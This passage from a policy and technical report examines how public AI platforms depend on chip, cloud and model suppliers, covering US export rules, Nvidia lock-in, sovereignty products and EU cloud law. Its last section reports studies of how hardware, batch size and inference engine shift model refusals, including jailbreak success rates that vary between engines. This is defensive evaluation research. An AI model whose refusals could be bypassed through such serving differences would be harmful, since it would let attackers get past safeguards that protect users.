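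However, this benefit comes from the contract, which an operator can buy without buying a whole stack. Red Hat, for example, sells support for vLLM. The engineering argument also depends on the supplier having tested the kind of work the customer does and continuing to sell, repair and fairly price the system for as long as the public needs it. A complete platform from one company can also narrow the choice of models, as Argonne's SambaNova machine does.

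### The American programme to export full-stack AI

The US government has made the integrated package part of its foreign policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, on exporting "the American AI technology stack", which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme. The department launched it on 21 October, the last day allowed, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* by the law firm Baker Botts.

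The programme's aims are mainly strategic. The administration, quoted by CyberScoop, wants "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" used worldwide and wants to "secure our continued technological dominance". The department also wants other countries to depend less on technology from America's adversaries. China is a real competitor. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Chinese company Zhipu AI offers foreign governments Chinese models together with machines to run them on. Buyers can host the system at home but still depend on Chinese technology. CSET expects American influence to work similarly, with chips, cloud services and models as "chokepoints" that keep allies tied to America even as they build more for themselves.

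Supporters think the combination makes the American offer strong. *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a comment to the Commerce Department from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, points to advanced chips, large cloud companies, good software and the capital to pay for them, all in one country. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, favours a programme that applies effective national security standards and spends public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, doubt that the programme is doing so and warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

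The rules appear in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The International Trade Administration (ITA) is the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports. It invited groups of companies to offer packages with five layers:

- hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, data storage and cloud services
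- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or government administration

A "full-stack" package under these rules can come from many suppliers. ITA does not limit how many members a consortium can have or require it to form a company. Each consortium must name an "anchor member", an American company that acts as its single contact with the US government for the programme. A foreign buyer has a single contact only if its own contract provides for one.

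The ownership rules favour American companies but leave some room for open models. ITA presumes that a package has enough American hardware if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from the United States. Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of any entity that owns a model in the package. An open-weight model meets the requirement if a qualifying American company installs, adapts, secures and supports it. An American company could therefore, in principle, build a package around Apertus, even though its developers are Swiss. The rules exclude Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can also supply the main hardware or the models for a package in its own country.

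When the department judges a proposal, it considers compliance with the rules, the order's policy goals, national security and cybersecurity. Those criteria cover who will use the exported system and how well the supplier protects it, but not monitoring a model's answers after delivery or recalling a faulty model. The programme therefore supports the engineering argument much better than the safety argument.

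The International Trade Administration (ITA) received 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) that a Commerce official said this was three times what the department had expected, and that officials worried about having too few staff. ITA had intended to decide on each proposal within 60 days of finding it complete. The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, four and a half months after applications closed.

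By then the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the winning packages. Salesforce, a business software company, offers its cloud architecture and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. American diplomats will present foreign governments with a menu of such packages. The chosen companies get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal financing, but ITA promises neither a licence nor a loan.

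A second phase was due to open for applications on 30 November. Companies can now seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers, Stan reports. The change suits buyers who already have some of the parts, such as a public platform that has a model and a chat page but needs accelerators. It also means the programme can support a sale that lacks the main benefit engineers claim for an integrated stack, that one supplier has tested everything together.

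### Where the two arguments conflict

Nvidia and Palantir attract customers by promising that nobody else will see their data. This privacy makes an integrated stack acceptable to many public bodies, but it also prevents the supplier from monitoring prompts and answers for misuse, which the safety argument for a single supplier requires. A city that ran such a system on its own premises would have to do its own monitoring, just as it would with an open-weight model on open software.

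The two arguments also lead to different behaviour in an emergency. A hospital or tax office that pays for reliability wants the service to keep running, while a careful overseer wants to be able to stop a model within minutes, perhaps before anyone is certain that something is wrong. If the contract penalises every interruption, the supplier loses money by stopping a model as a precaution. A public body could agree in advance that the supplier may withdraw a model for safety reasons and will keep an older one ready to take over, but it would have to ask for those terms.

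A supplier's skill at maintaining hardware is also weak evidence that it can keep models safe. Nvidia can be the best company to repair a rack of accelerators without knowing much about how people misuse chatbots. It also disagrees with the central point of the safety argument. In its open letter, it asked governments not to restrict open weights prematurely. A public body that buys Nvidia's stack because it wants strict control over models would be relying on a company that campaigns for their release.

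A sole operator may also misuse its control or come under pressure to do so. A government could also use the power to withdraw a dangerous model in a trade dispute. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held that month. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised the opposite problem, because the company used its control to refuse the government. People who approve of central control usually have a particular controller in mind, and they may change their minds if the company's owner or the government changes.

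A public laboratory could be the controller that the safety argument requires, and it would not have to buy everything from one supplier. It could train a powerful model, keep the weights and monitor its users while running the model on chips from several makers, as Anthropic does with Claude. It could still withdraw the model, and it would depend less on any one chipmaker. However, outside researchers could examine the model only on the laboratory's terms.

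## How far a public platform can free itself from its suppliers

A public platform can download its model and inference engine and keep both permanently, but it has to keep renting or buying machines to run them. Nvidia makes most of the accelerators in those machines, so a platform that wants to depend less on its suppliers has to start with the accelerators.

### Why customers stay with Nvidia

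Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 to let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation, and engineers have since written thousands of kernels in it. Nvidia also supplies libraries, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and NCCL for passing results between chips, and tools that show why a kernel is slow. Most people who do this work learned it on Nvidia hardware. A customer that switches to another supplier's chips has to replace the software and retrain its staff, without at first getting a better service.

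New models add to Nvidia's advantage. Researchers who invent an operation usually write its first kernel for the Nvidia chips they already have, so the model runs best on that hardware and the next buyer has a reason to choose it. Apertus, for example, applies an uncommon formula called xIELU between its layers. A fast CUDA kernel exists for xIELU, but where the software cannot use it, it falls back on a slower version in ordinary PyTorch. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that GPUs dominate for reasons "as much ecosystem as architecture".

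Open-source software can also favor one supplier's chips. The maintainers of vLLM run automatic tests on every change to the engine, and they need the right machines to do so. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 they had many tests for Nvidia's B200 and none for AMD's rival chip, the MI355X. AMD had given them too few machines, though it was starting to provide more. Two recent versions of vLLM failed on the AMD chip, so the InferenceX testers had to use a modified copy of a much older version.

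Only large customers can easily afford to leave a chip supplier. Public AI budgeted about $41,000 a month for GPUs at launch. Suppose another chip would cut this by 30 percent, and switching would take two engineers six months at $15,000 each per month. The switch would cost $180,000 and take more than 14 months to pay for itself. A company that spends a hundred times as much on chips would recover the same cost in under a week. This helps explain why OpenAI plans to use six gigawatts of AMD chips while many small platforms stay with their current supplier.

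### Making software portable

Programmers have tried to reduce dependence on one chipmaker at several levels of software. AMD's ROCm, which works closest to the chip, includes HIP, a programming language so similar to Nvidia's CUDA that a converter can translate much of the code automatically. The translated code may still run slowly. Nvidia's chips run threads (parallel strands of a calculation) in groups of 32, while AMD's main data-centre chips use groups of 64, and code tuned for one size may waste some of the other chip's capacity.

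Compilers can take over some of this tuning. Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI, lets a programmer describe an operation on a block of numbers, and its compiler produces code for Nvidia, AMD or Intel chips. XLA, which began at Google, takes a whole model's calculations, merges neighbouring steps and generates code for TPUs, GPUs or CPUs.

Platform operators get most of their portability from the inference engine. One such engine, vLLM, handles users' requests the same way whatever the chip and calls a separate back end for each kind of chip, so an operator can change chips without rewriting its gateway or chat page. Some back ends are part of vLLM, and chipmakers or volunteers maintain others as plug-ins.

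Kernels written for CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips, run only on Ascend, so CANN offers a platform a different supplier more than a way to move between suppliers. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source, and vLLM has a plug-in for Ascend. Public bodies outside China also face a legal risk, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break American export rules.

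With all of these methods, someone still has to write the code specific to each chip, and much of it can be missing. For *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Harvard and Meta tested eight kinds of accelerator, using physical machines where they could. PyTorch has more than 3,000 operations, but the software for SambaNova's and Groq's chips supported only a few hundred. Groq's lacked PyTorch's standard commands for matrix multiplication and for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half, and even then only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked.

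Those researchers wanted to run their own programs and take measurements inside the chips. Serving only models on the maker's list is much easier, and Argonne does this with the two models on its SambaNova machine. But a platform that does this has to wait for the maker before it can add a model, so it has replaced one dependence with another.

### Speed and cost on different chips

The more unusual chips can be very fast. When Golden and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with few requests at a time, a Cerebras system took 23 percent as long per token as Nvidia's H100. Groq took 30 percent and SambaNova 49 percent, but the team could measure those two only through the companies' online services. With more requests at once, SambaNova's chips, AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs, and Google's TPUs did better in the team's modelling of a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

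Public services also have quiet hours, and some specialised machines draw much of their maximum power even when idle. An idle Cerebras system drew 80 percent of its maximum and a SambaNova system 40 percent, compared with 20 percent for Nvidia and AMD GPUs. A university chatbot that few people use at night would therefore lose much of the efficiency expected from these machines.

AMD is therefore the more practical alternative for most large public platforms. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has tested AMD's chips against Nvidia's for longer than most. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel et al., 2025), a six-month comparison, found that the better chip depended on the task. The firm now runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that repeats its tests as the software changes. Both chipmakers lend the firm machines and engineers, so the results show what experts can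 achieve and may overstate the performance a small public team would get.

In the February 2026 tests, AMD's MI355X nearly matched Nvidia's B200 on the model DeepSeek R1 when both used 8-bit numbers and the open-source engine SGLang. The largest AI services combine three further techniques: processing prompts and generating answers on separate groups of chips, spreading the specialised parts of a model across many chips, and storing numbers in 4 bits to save memory. AMD's software handled some of these well separately but fell far behind Nvidia's when Patel and colleagues combined them. Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, widened the gap. A public platform that runs a 70-billion-parameter model on a single server has little need for that combination, so AMD's main weakness matters less to it.

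Later tests cover newer models. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) compares three of them on AMD machines lent by TensorWave, a cloud company that specialises in AMD chips. SemiAnalysis has added AgentX, a test that replays real coding sessions with very long inputs. The table draws on three SemiAnalysis reports: *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, and *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar*, which uses shorter inputs.

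| Model | Chips | Engine | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | MI355X, B200 | Each maker's own | AMD 30% more output (median) | Signal65 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MI355X, B200 | vLLM | AMD 27% more output (median) | Signal65 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | MI355X, B200 | vLLM | Nvidia 17% more output (median) | Signal65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | MI355X, B200 | SGLang on AMD, vLLM on Nvidia | Equal value for money until 21 August 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
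| GLM 5.3 | AMD, Nvidia | SGLang | Nvidia up to 5 times cheaper at 150 tokens a second per user | SemiAnalysis |
| MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 | MI355X, GB300 | Not stated | Nvidia 11% cheaper per token | SemiAnalysis |

A cheaper chip does not always produce cheaper answers. SemiAnalysis estimates that a very large operator pays $2.31 an hour to own a GB300 and $1.50 for an MI355X. The GB300 is still 11 percent cheaper per token on MiniMax, so it must produce about 1.7 times as many tokens an hour. The fivefold gap on GLM 5.3, at 150 tokens a second, matters to programs that work through long tasks but hardly at all to someone chatting, because few people read faster than about six tokens a second.

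Chip makers choose their test settings with care. In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*, AMD objects that Nvidia's published comparison used 4-bit numbers and a strong setting for predicting several tokens at once. AMD claims a clear cost advantage over Nvidia's GB300 when many people use the system, with 8-bit numbers and multi-token prediction turned off. Both sets of figures can be accurate because they describe different ways of running the same model.

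Even Nvidia's customers can fall behind if their chips lack the right software. The new model Kimi K3 runs poorly on Nvidia's older Hopper chips because nobody has written the kernels it needs, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. On the same model, AMD's chip with AMD's own engine beats Nvidia's GB300 over part of the range of speeds. Software changes alone nearly doubled AMD's output on one DeepSeek configuration in less than two months. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of catching Nvidia, but abandoned that view within six months.

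These results suggest that a platform can leave Nvidia without a large penalty if it runs a popular model on a well-supported engine. With a less common model such as Apertus, it may have to pay for the kernels itself. It should test a new chip with its own model and typical traffic before buying, and check separately that the model's answers stay the same.

A platform can also reduce its dependence on accelerator suppliers by using small models, which can run without accelerators. Intel claims that its Xeon 6 processors can serve many models with fewer than 20 billion parameters quickly enough for a production service. That is a vendor's figure, but the Public AI Inference Utility does run the small Apertus model on Intel processors.

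### What "sovereign" products change

Companies now sell governments independence as a product. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) asked how much independence the buyers get. They reviewed company announcements and news reports about Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. To exclude ordinary sales, they counted only projects that belonged to initiatives marketed as sovereign. For Nvidia, they counted only sites that the company or its partners called "AI factories". By June 2026 they had found such factories in 25 countries, along with 18 projects called OpenAI for Countries. They then looked at a selection of smaller companies around the world.

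They sort the cloud products into three tiers:

- An American company runs the cloud and adds controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys elsewhere so that it cannot read their data.
- A local company runs the cloud with American technology. France's S3NS, which the French group Thales controls, is built on Google Cloud.
- The cloud runs on the customer's premises or in another secure site, disconnected from the supplier's network. Defence and intelligence agencies are the main customers.

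The first tier leaves the supplier subject to American law. Microsoft and AWS have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that such an order is possible. The second tier gives better protection against foreign demands for data, but the local company still needs updates from its American partner. The third tier should best survive a sudden disconnection, although the brief reports doubts about how isolated some of these systems are.

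The brief concludes that sovereign products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A country that buys an AI factory can keep its data at home, and its developers may get access to GPUs for the first time, but the country then depends more heavily on Nvidia. The smaller companies all relied on foreign parts too. Sovereign Australia AI, for instance, uses Nvidia chips. A supplier can also leave for its own reasons, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate data-centre project in Britain.

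Public announcements are good evidence of who supplies what, but weaker evidence of how hard it would be to leave a supplier, which depends on contracts and software that the researchers did not examine. According to the brief, moving from Nvidia to AMD or Intel would mean rewriting a lot of code. The benchmarks above suggest that this is true of new or unusual models and much less true of popular ones. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the brief's authors is a consultant to Google. The brief's main finding is more credible because it contradicts those companies' marketing, but its advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers is more in line with the companies' interests.

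### Managing dependence instead of ending it

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for that advice. The report, written for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, calls independence at every layer "structurally infeasible for almost any country". AI needs minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people, and a few countries or companies control several of these. By the report's ratings, the European Union has leading members at every layer except computing hardware, and that one gap leaves it dependent. Governments that try to build everything may end up with expensive systems that hardly anyone uses.

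The report recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government lists its dependencies layer by layer, works on those it can realistically change, and finds several suppliers or partners for the rest. It also writes technical standards into its contracts so that it can move its data and software. A public platform can follow the same steps on a smaller scale. For example, it can refuse a login service that will not export its users' accounts, even if it cannot make its own chips.

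The advice to diversify is the weak point. A platform with contracts at Amazon, Microsoft and Google is safer if one of them raises its prices or has an outage, but a single US government order could affect all three. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that the strongest rivals to the big American companies are also American. Even chips from competing brands often come from the same factory. Diversification therefore protects a platform much better against commercial trouble than against political trouble, unless some of its suppliers answer to a different government. Brookings also takes donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC, all of which would benefit if governments stopped trying to replace them.

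A government also has to decide which kind of control it wants. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty, which covers ownership, jurisdiction and compliance, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and keep it running. For example, Swiss law applies to the data on the Utility's servers in Zurich, but Amazon runs the machines. If Amazon switched them off, a Swiss court might eventually award damages, but nobody could use the chat page in the meantime.

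Cruzes, an engineer at the network equipment company Ciena who writes in a personal capacity, also rates how easily different kinds of work can move. Training is hard to move because thousands of chips have to work in step. Serving answers is easier, and large batches of work that nobody is waiting for are easiest. He bases these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. If they are right, a platform that only serves finished models can gain operational control much more easily than one that trains them.

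### The European Union's June 2026 package

The European Commission has tried to change what public bodies buy. In June 2026 it presented a technology sovereignty package covering semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open-source software, as Aldane reported in *European Commission tables tech sovereignty package for AI, cloud and opensource*. The package revises the EU's Chips Act and adds new programmes, according to Hale's *EU reveals new plans to cut reliance on US and Chinese tech* (2026).

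The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, dated 3 June, is the part that matters most to public platforms. According to the European Parliament briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), it addresses the EU's shortage of data centres and its reliance on foreign companies for the cloud and AI services that run in them. Building more data centres would not by itself end that reliance, because an American company can own a data centre in Frankfurt. Several European organisations support the proposal. Others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory and worry about losing access to the market.

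The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" and require public bodies to assess their risks before buying. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), a report published by the think tank Open Future, expects the Act to "preserve the status quo". The proposal presents dependence on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but handles it with information-security methods. It also uses a legal test, whether a service helps preserve "public order", that in the report's view would exclude public-sector activities from part of the scheme. A city's chatbot could be secure and useful but completely dependent on one foreign company, and such a test might not give the city a reason to change.

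The proposal is not yet law. The Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and the Parliament's briefing of 18 November still lists it as legislation in progress. The Parliament and the member states' governments must first agree on a text, so a platform that signs a contract now has to negotiate its own exit terms.

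### Taking the Utility apart

The Public AI Inference Utility has published enough of its design for an outsider to work out what would happen if any one supplier withdrew. The following table is based on the design that Jourdan and colleagues describe. The times are rough estimates made for this example and assume two or three engineers, money for a new host, and recent backups outside Amazon.

| Layer | Who could withdraw it | What could replace it | Estimated time |
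|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers for the 70B Apertus | Amazon, or the US government through Amazon | GPUs at another partner, such as Exoscale or Jülich | Hours if the partner has room, 1–3 months if not |
| Intel servers for the 8B Apertus | Amazon | Similar servers from many hosting companies | 2–5 days |
| Server management (Amazon EKS) | Amazon | Kubernetes, the open-source system that EKS runs | 1–3 weeks |
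| Inference engine (vLLM) | Nobody, once saved | SGLang, if it supports Apertus | No immediate need; 2–6 weeks |
| Model (Apertus) | Nobody, once saved; Swiss AI could stop updating it | EuroLLM or another open model | No immediate need; 2–4 weeks |
| Gateway and chat page (LiteLLM, Open WebUI) | Nobody, once saved | Other open-source programs | No immediate need; 1–2 weeks |
| Filter (Bedrock Guardrails) | Amazon | An open-weight filter model | 3–8 weeks, mostly for testing |
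| Login (Cognito) | Amazon | Keycloak, an open-source login server | 1–3 weeks |
| Database, cache and files | Amazon | PostgreSQL, Valkey and any compatible file store | 3–10 days |
| Content delivery and firewall | Amazon | Cloudflare or a European competitor | 1–3 days |

Seven of the ten items in the table depend on Amazon. The engineers could replace any one of them without much trouble, but if Amazon closed the account, they would have to replace all seven at once. On these estimates, they could restore a basic chat page with one model, no user accounts and a simple filter in about a week, and the full service in two to three months.

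The chips are not the hardest part to replace. Public AI launched with six computing partners in five countries. A few weeks later, the Apertus team wanted to demonstrate the model at an AWS event, and that week the engineers shifted most of the traffic to Amazon's servers in Zurich. Requests can therefore move quickly between hosts, although this move was towards Amazon. Most of the other partners also use Nvidia chips, so leaving Amazon would not end the platform's dependence on Nvidia. If Nvidia stopped selling to a partner, the partner's existing chips would keep working, but it would have trouble expanding or finding spare parts.

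The smaller Amazon services could cause more trouble. Cognito's logout did not follow the usual standard for login systems, so Public AI considered altering the chat software and adding a small program to imitate the expected steps. A new login service would make that work useless. Amazon does not let customers export passwords from Cognito, so every user with a password would have to set a new one, and some probably would not. The filter is easy to disconnect because LiteLLM calls it as a separate step, but checking whether a new filter blocks the right things in German, Romansh and dozens of other languages would take much longer.

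A supplier could also withdraw only its financial support. The Utility's first Amazon credits lasted far longer than the team had projected, but they would eventually run out. The team added Intel servers from the same Amazon region, so it had a second kind of chip but still depended on Amazon.

The Utility could reduce some of this dependence cheaply and without new chips. It could keep daily backups with another partner, run its own login server and test an open filter alongside Amazon's.

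### What independence costs

A platform that buys its machines avoids the risk of losing a rental contract, but it has to pay in advance. At the prices in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the 24 A100 chips that Public AI planned for its launch would cost $240,000 to $360,000. That equals six to nine months of its launch budget, not counting servers, electricity, networking and repairs. A smaller service needs less. Purdue University in Indiana, for example, set up its campus platform with about $100,000 of hardware.

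Large operators pay much less for the same work. Public AI's budget came to about $2.36 per GPU-hour for the A100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020. SemiAnalysis estimates that a very large company pays slightly less, $2.31 an hour, to own and run a GB300, which is many times faster. The comparison is inexact because the first figure is a rental price and the second is an owner's cost, but a public platform should not expect independence to save money. Meinhardt and colleagues note that "sovereign" versions of the big commercial clouds also cost more than the ordinary ones and are harder to run.

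Staff can cost more than chips. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. A hosting company spreads that cost over thousands of customers. A small platform can save money by leaving overnight faults until morning, which may be fine for a research tool but not for an emergency service.

The platform also gives up some capability, because the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months. This delay hardly matters for translating letters or summarising minutes, but it matters more for difficult programming or for finding security flaws before an attacker does.

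Open models trail closed ones, and many public platforms fall further behind because the best open-weight models are too large for their machines. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 800 gigabytes, more than a server with eight of the larger A100s can hold in GPU memory. Eight B200s have enough memory, but the chips alone cost $240,000 to $320,000. A platform with a modest budget can therefore run only the smaller open models.

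### Rehearsing an exit

To find out how dependent a platform is on a supplier, its operator has to try leaving that supplier, because reading contracts or counting suppliers can't settle the question. The operator can try this on a copy of the service, much as hospitals test their emergency generators by cutting the mains supply.

A useful test for the Utility would begin with a copy without access to any Amazon account. Engineers would restore it from backups at another partner and record how long it took to answer the first question, serve the normal number of users, and bring back the filter and logins. They would also record the cost and how many volunteers managed to sign in again. A second test would move the 70B Apertus from Nvidia to AMD chips and count the hours engineers spent on kernels and repairs. Neither Jourdan and colleagues nor Public AI describes such a test.

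If the results showed that a small team could restore the full service in a week, HAI's warning about dependence would matter much less to platforms built from open parts, and a government could reasonably accept a cheap contract with a large American company. If the work took six months, the open licences would be giving the platform little practical protection. A supplier that knew the result could also judge whether a threat to leave was credible.

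One successful test would not be enough, because engineers keep adding convenient services and the backups and instructions go out of date. A public body that pays for a platform could ask for a test every year and make the operator publish how long it took and how much it cost. The public body should hold the first test before the contract is signed, while the supplier still has a reason to help.

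## Whether a model behaves the same on different chips

An operator that moves a model to another kind of chip needs to know whether the model will still refuse the same requests. The developer may have run its safety tests only on Nvidia GPUs. Argonne already serves gpt-oss-120b on both Nvidia and SambaNova chips, and a safety test on one is a good guide to the other only if the model behaves the same on both. A model with the same weights often writes different text on different machines, even with all deliberate randomness turned off. Most of these differences look harmless, but some other changes that operators make when they switch hardware do affect refusals.

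### Why the same sum comes out differently

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds any result that doesn't fit. Because of this rounding, the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result. Many models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. When a chip adds 1 to 256, the exact answer, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

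In practice the error is much smaller, because many kernels keep the running total in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. FP32 would give 258 in either order. Longer FP32 sums still depend on the order of addition, but only in their last digits. When the kernel rounds the total back to BF16, that small difference can change which of two neighbouring BF16 numbers it produces, and the model's later layers carry the change forward.

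The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the kernel. To add a long list quickly, the GPU splits it among many small processors and then combines their subtotals. The kernel determines how the list is split, and Nvidia's library picks a kernel to suit the GPU and the size of the calculation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven FP32 matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPU, the A100, L40S and H100. None gave identical results on all three. Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of this work in ordinary use, also round differently from one generation to the next, and Nvidia does not document how. Chips from other makers have different circuits and need different kernels.

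Answers can also vary on a single machine. The number of requests that the inference engine batches together affects how the kernels split their sums, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this is the main reason a service gives varying answers to a repeated question. The kernels that models normally use for inference give the same result every time for the same batch, so the variation doesn't usually come from processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. Batch size can also affect answers on CPUs and TPUs.

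### From a rounding error to a different text

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At "temperature 0", the setting that removes deliberate randomness, the engine always picks the most probable one. Rounding doesn't change the choice when one token is far ahead, but it can reverse the order of two that are nearly tied.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered the same question differently in two runs. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. The answers differed from that word on because each later word depended on the ones before it.

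Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true.

Near-ties between candidate tokens are rare, but a long answer is likely to contain some. Cooper and colleagues found that for about 1 percent of tokens, the leading candidate was at most 1.1 times as likely as the runner-up. Switching between two Nvidia GPUs typically changed the ratio between the two probabilities by about 6 percent. On these figures, roughly three tokens in 1,000 would change, so a 300-token answer would have about a 60 percent chance of diverging. This fits their results on maths and science problems, where between 31 and 100 percent of answers differed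 on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and the test.

A model's text can change from one set-up to another without much change in its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups was 9 percentage points on a competition maths test, and answer lengths varied by about 9,000 tokens. That test has 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point, although more than 90 percent of its answers diverged.

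Experimental conclusions can also hold when the GPU changes. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes an experiment with a small model that was repeated on a second Nvidia GPU of the same generation. About 58 percent of the outputs changed, but all nine conclusions that the repeat covered stayed the same, and no accuracy score moved by more than 1 point. Scores can vary more on a mixed set of GPUs. In *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen model's scores on a science test averaged 61.7 percent on one type of Nvidia GPU and 60.1 percent, with a wider spread, on a mixture.

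### Chips from different makers

Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia GPUs, which share much of their software. Fewer studies compare chips from different makers. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) generated more than 100,000 variants of 4,000 existing models and ran them on hardware from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Apple and Huawei. On the Apple and Huawei platforms, more than 5 percent of outputs showed discrepancies. Some arose because the makers had implemented an operation differently or because the software differed in how it handled exceptional values, such as the result of dividing by zero. The team generated the variants automatically to expose faults, so this rate probably overstates what users of a popular chatbot would see.

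*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) compares four language models on AMD and Nvidia GPUs. In one experiment, two smaller "student" models learned from the outputs of a larger model, which ran on AMD for one student and Nvidia for the other. With every random choice fixed, the two students still answered 431 questions of a general-knowledge test differently. Small differences between chips can therefore affect new models trained on the outputs. The comparison covers numerical agreement, matching tokens and accuracy, but not refusals.

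None of these comparisons between chipmakers measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The best evidence on safety comes from experiments that change the batch size, inference engine or number format rather than the chipmaker.

### When a changed answer matters for safety

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests on each of two chips, but on each chip it answers three requests that it refuses on the other. Neither chip is safer overall, but an operator who looked only at the changed answers could find three alarming examples for either one. To compare the chips fairly, the operator has to count changes in both directions and check whether the refusal rate differs.

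The rate is a good measure for ordinary abuse, where one more bad answer does limited harm. It is less reassuring when a single answer could help someone make a weapon. Even then, changing the chip adds little to an attacker's chances on most chatbots, because these chatbots already choose words partly at random and an attacker can send the same prompt many times.

Changes in batch size, which disturb a model's calculations in much the same way as a change of chip, seem to have little effect on refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to three small models in batches of different sizes. Automatic scoring found changes in 0.51 percent of safety results, but a manual review showed that most were only reworded refusals, and the corrected rate was about 0.16 percent. Across 15 models, the automatically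 scored rate ranged from 0 to 2.39 percent, and about twice as many answers changed from compliance to refusal as from refusal to compliance. One person did the manual review, and the experiments covered few large models, so the exact rates are less certain than the finding that the effect is small.

The choice of inference engine can matter much more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models on the same Nvidia H100 with five engines and a reference program. Depending on the engine, the success rate of jailbreak attempts on one small reasoning model varied by 8.9 percentage points, and its score on a maths test varied by 16.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all jailbreak attempts on every engine.

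Much of the gap in the maths scores came from settings, which operators can correct. Ollama added an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalised repeated words, and both made the model worse at maths. The team did not trace the causes of the jailbreak results, so settings could also explain those results.

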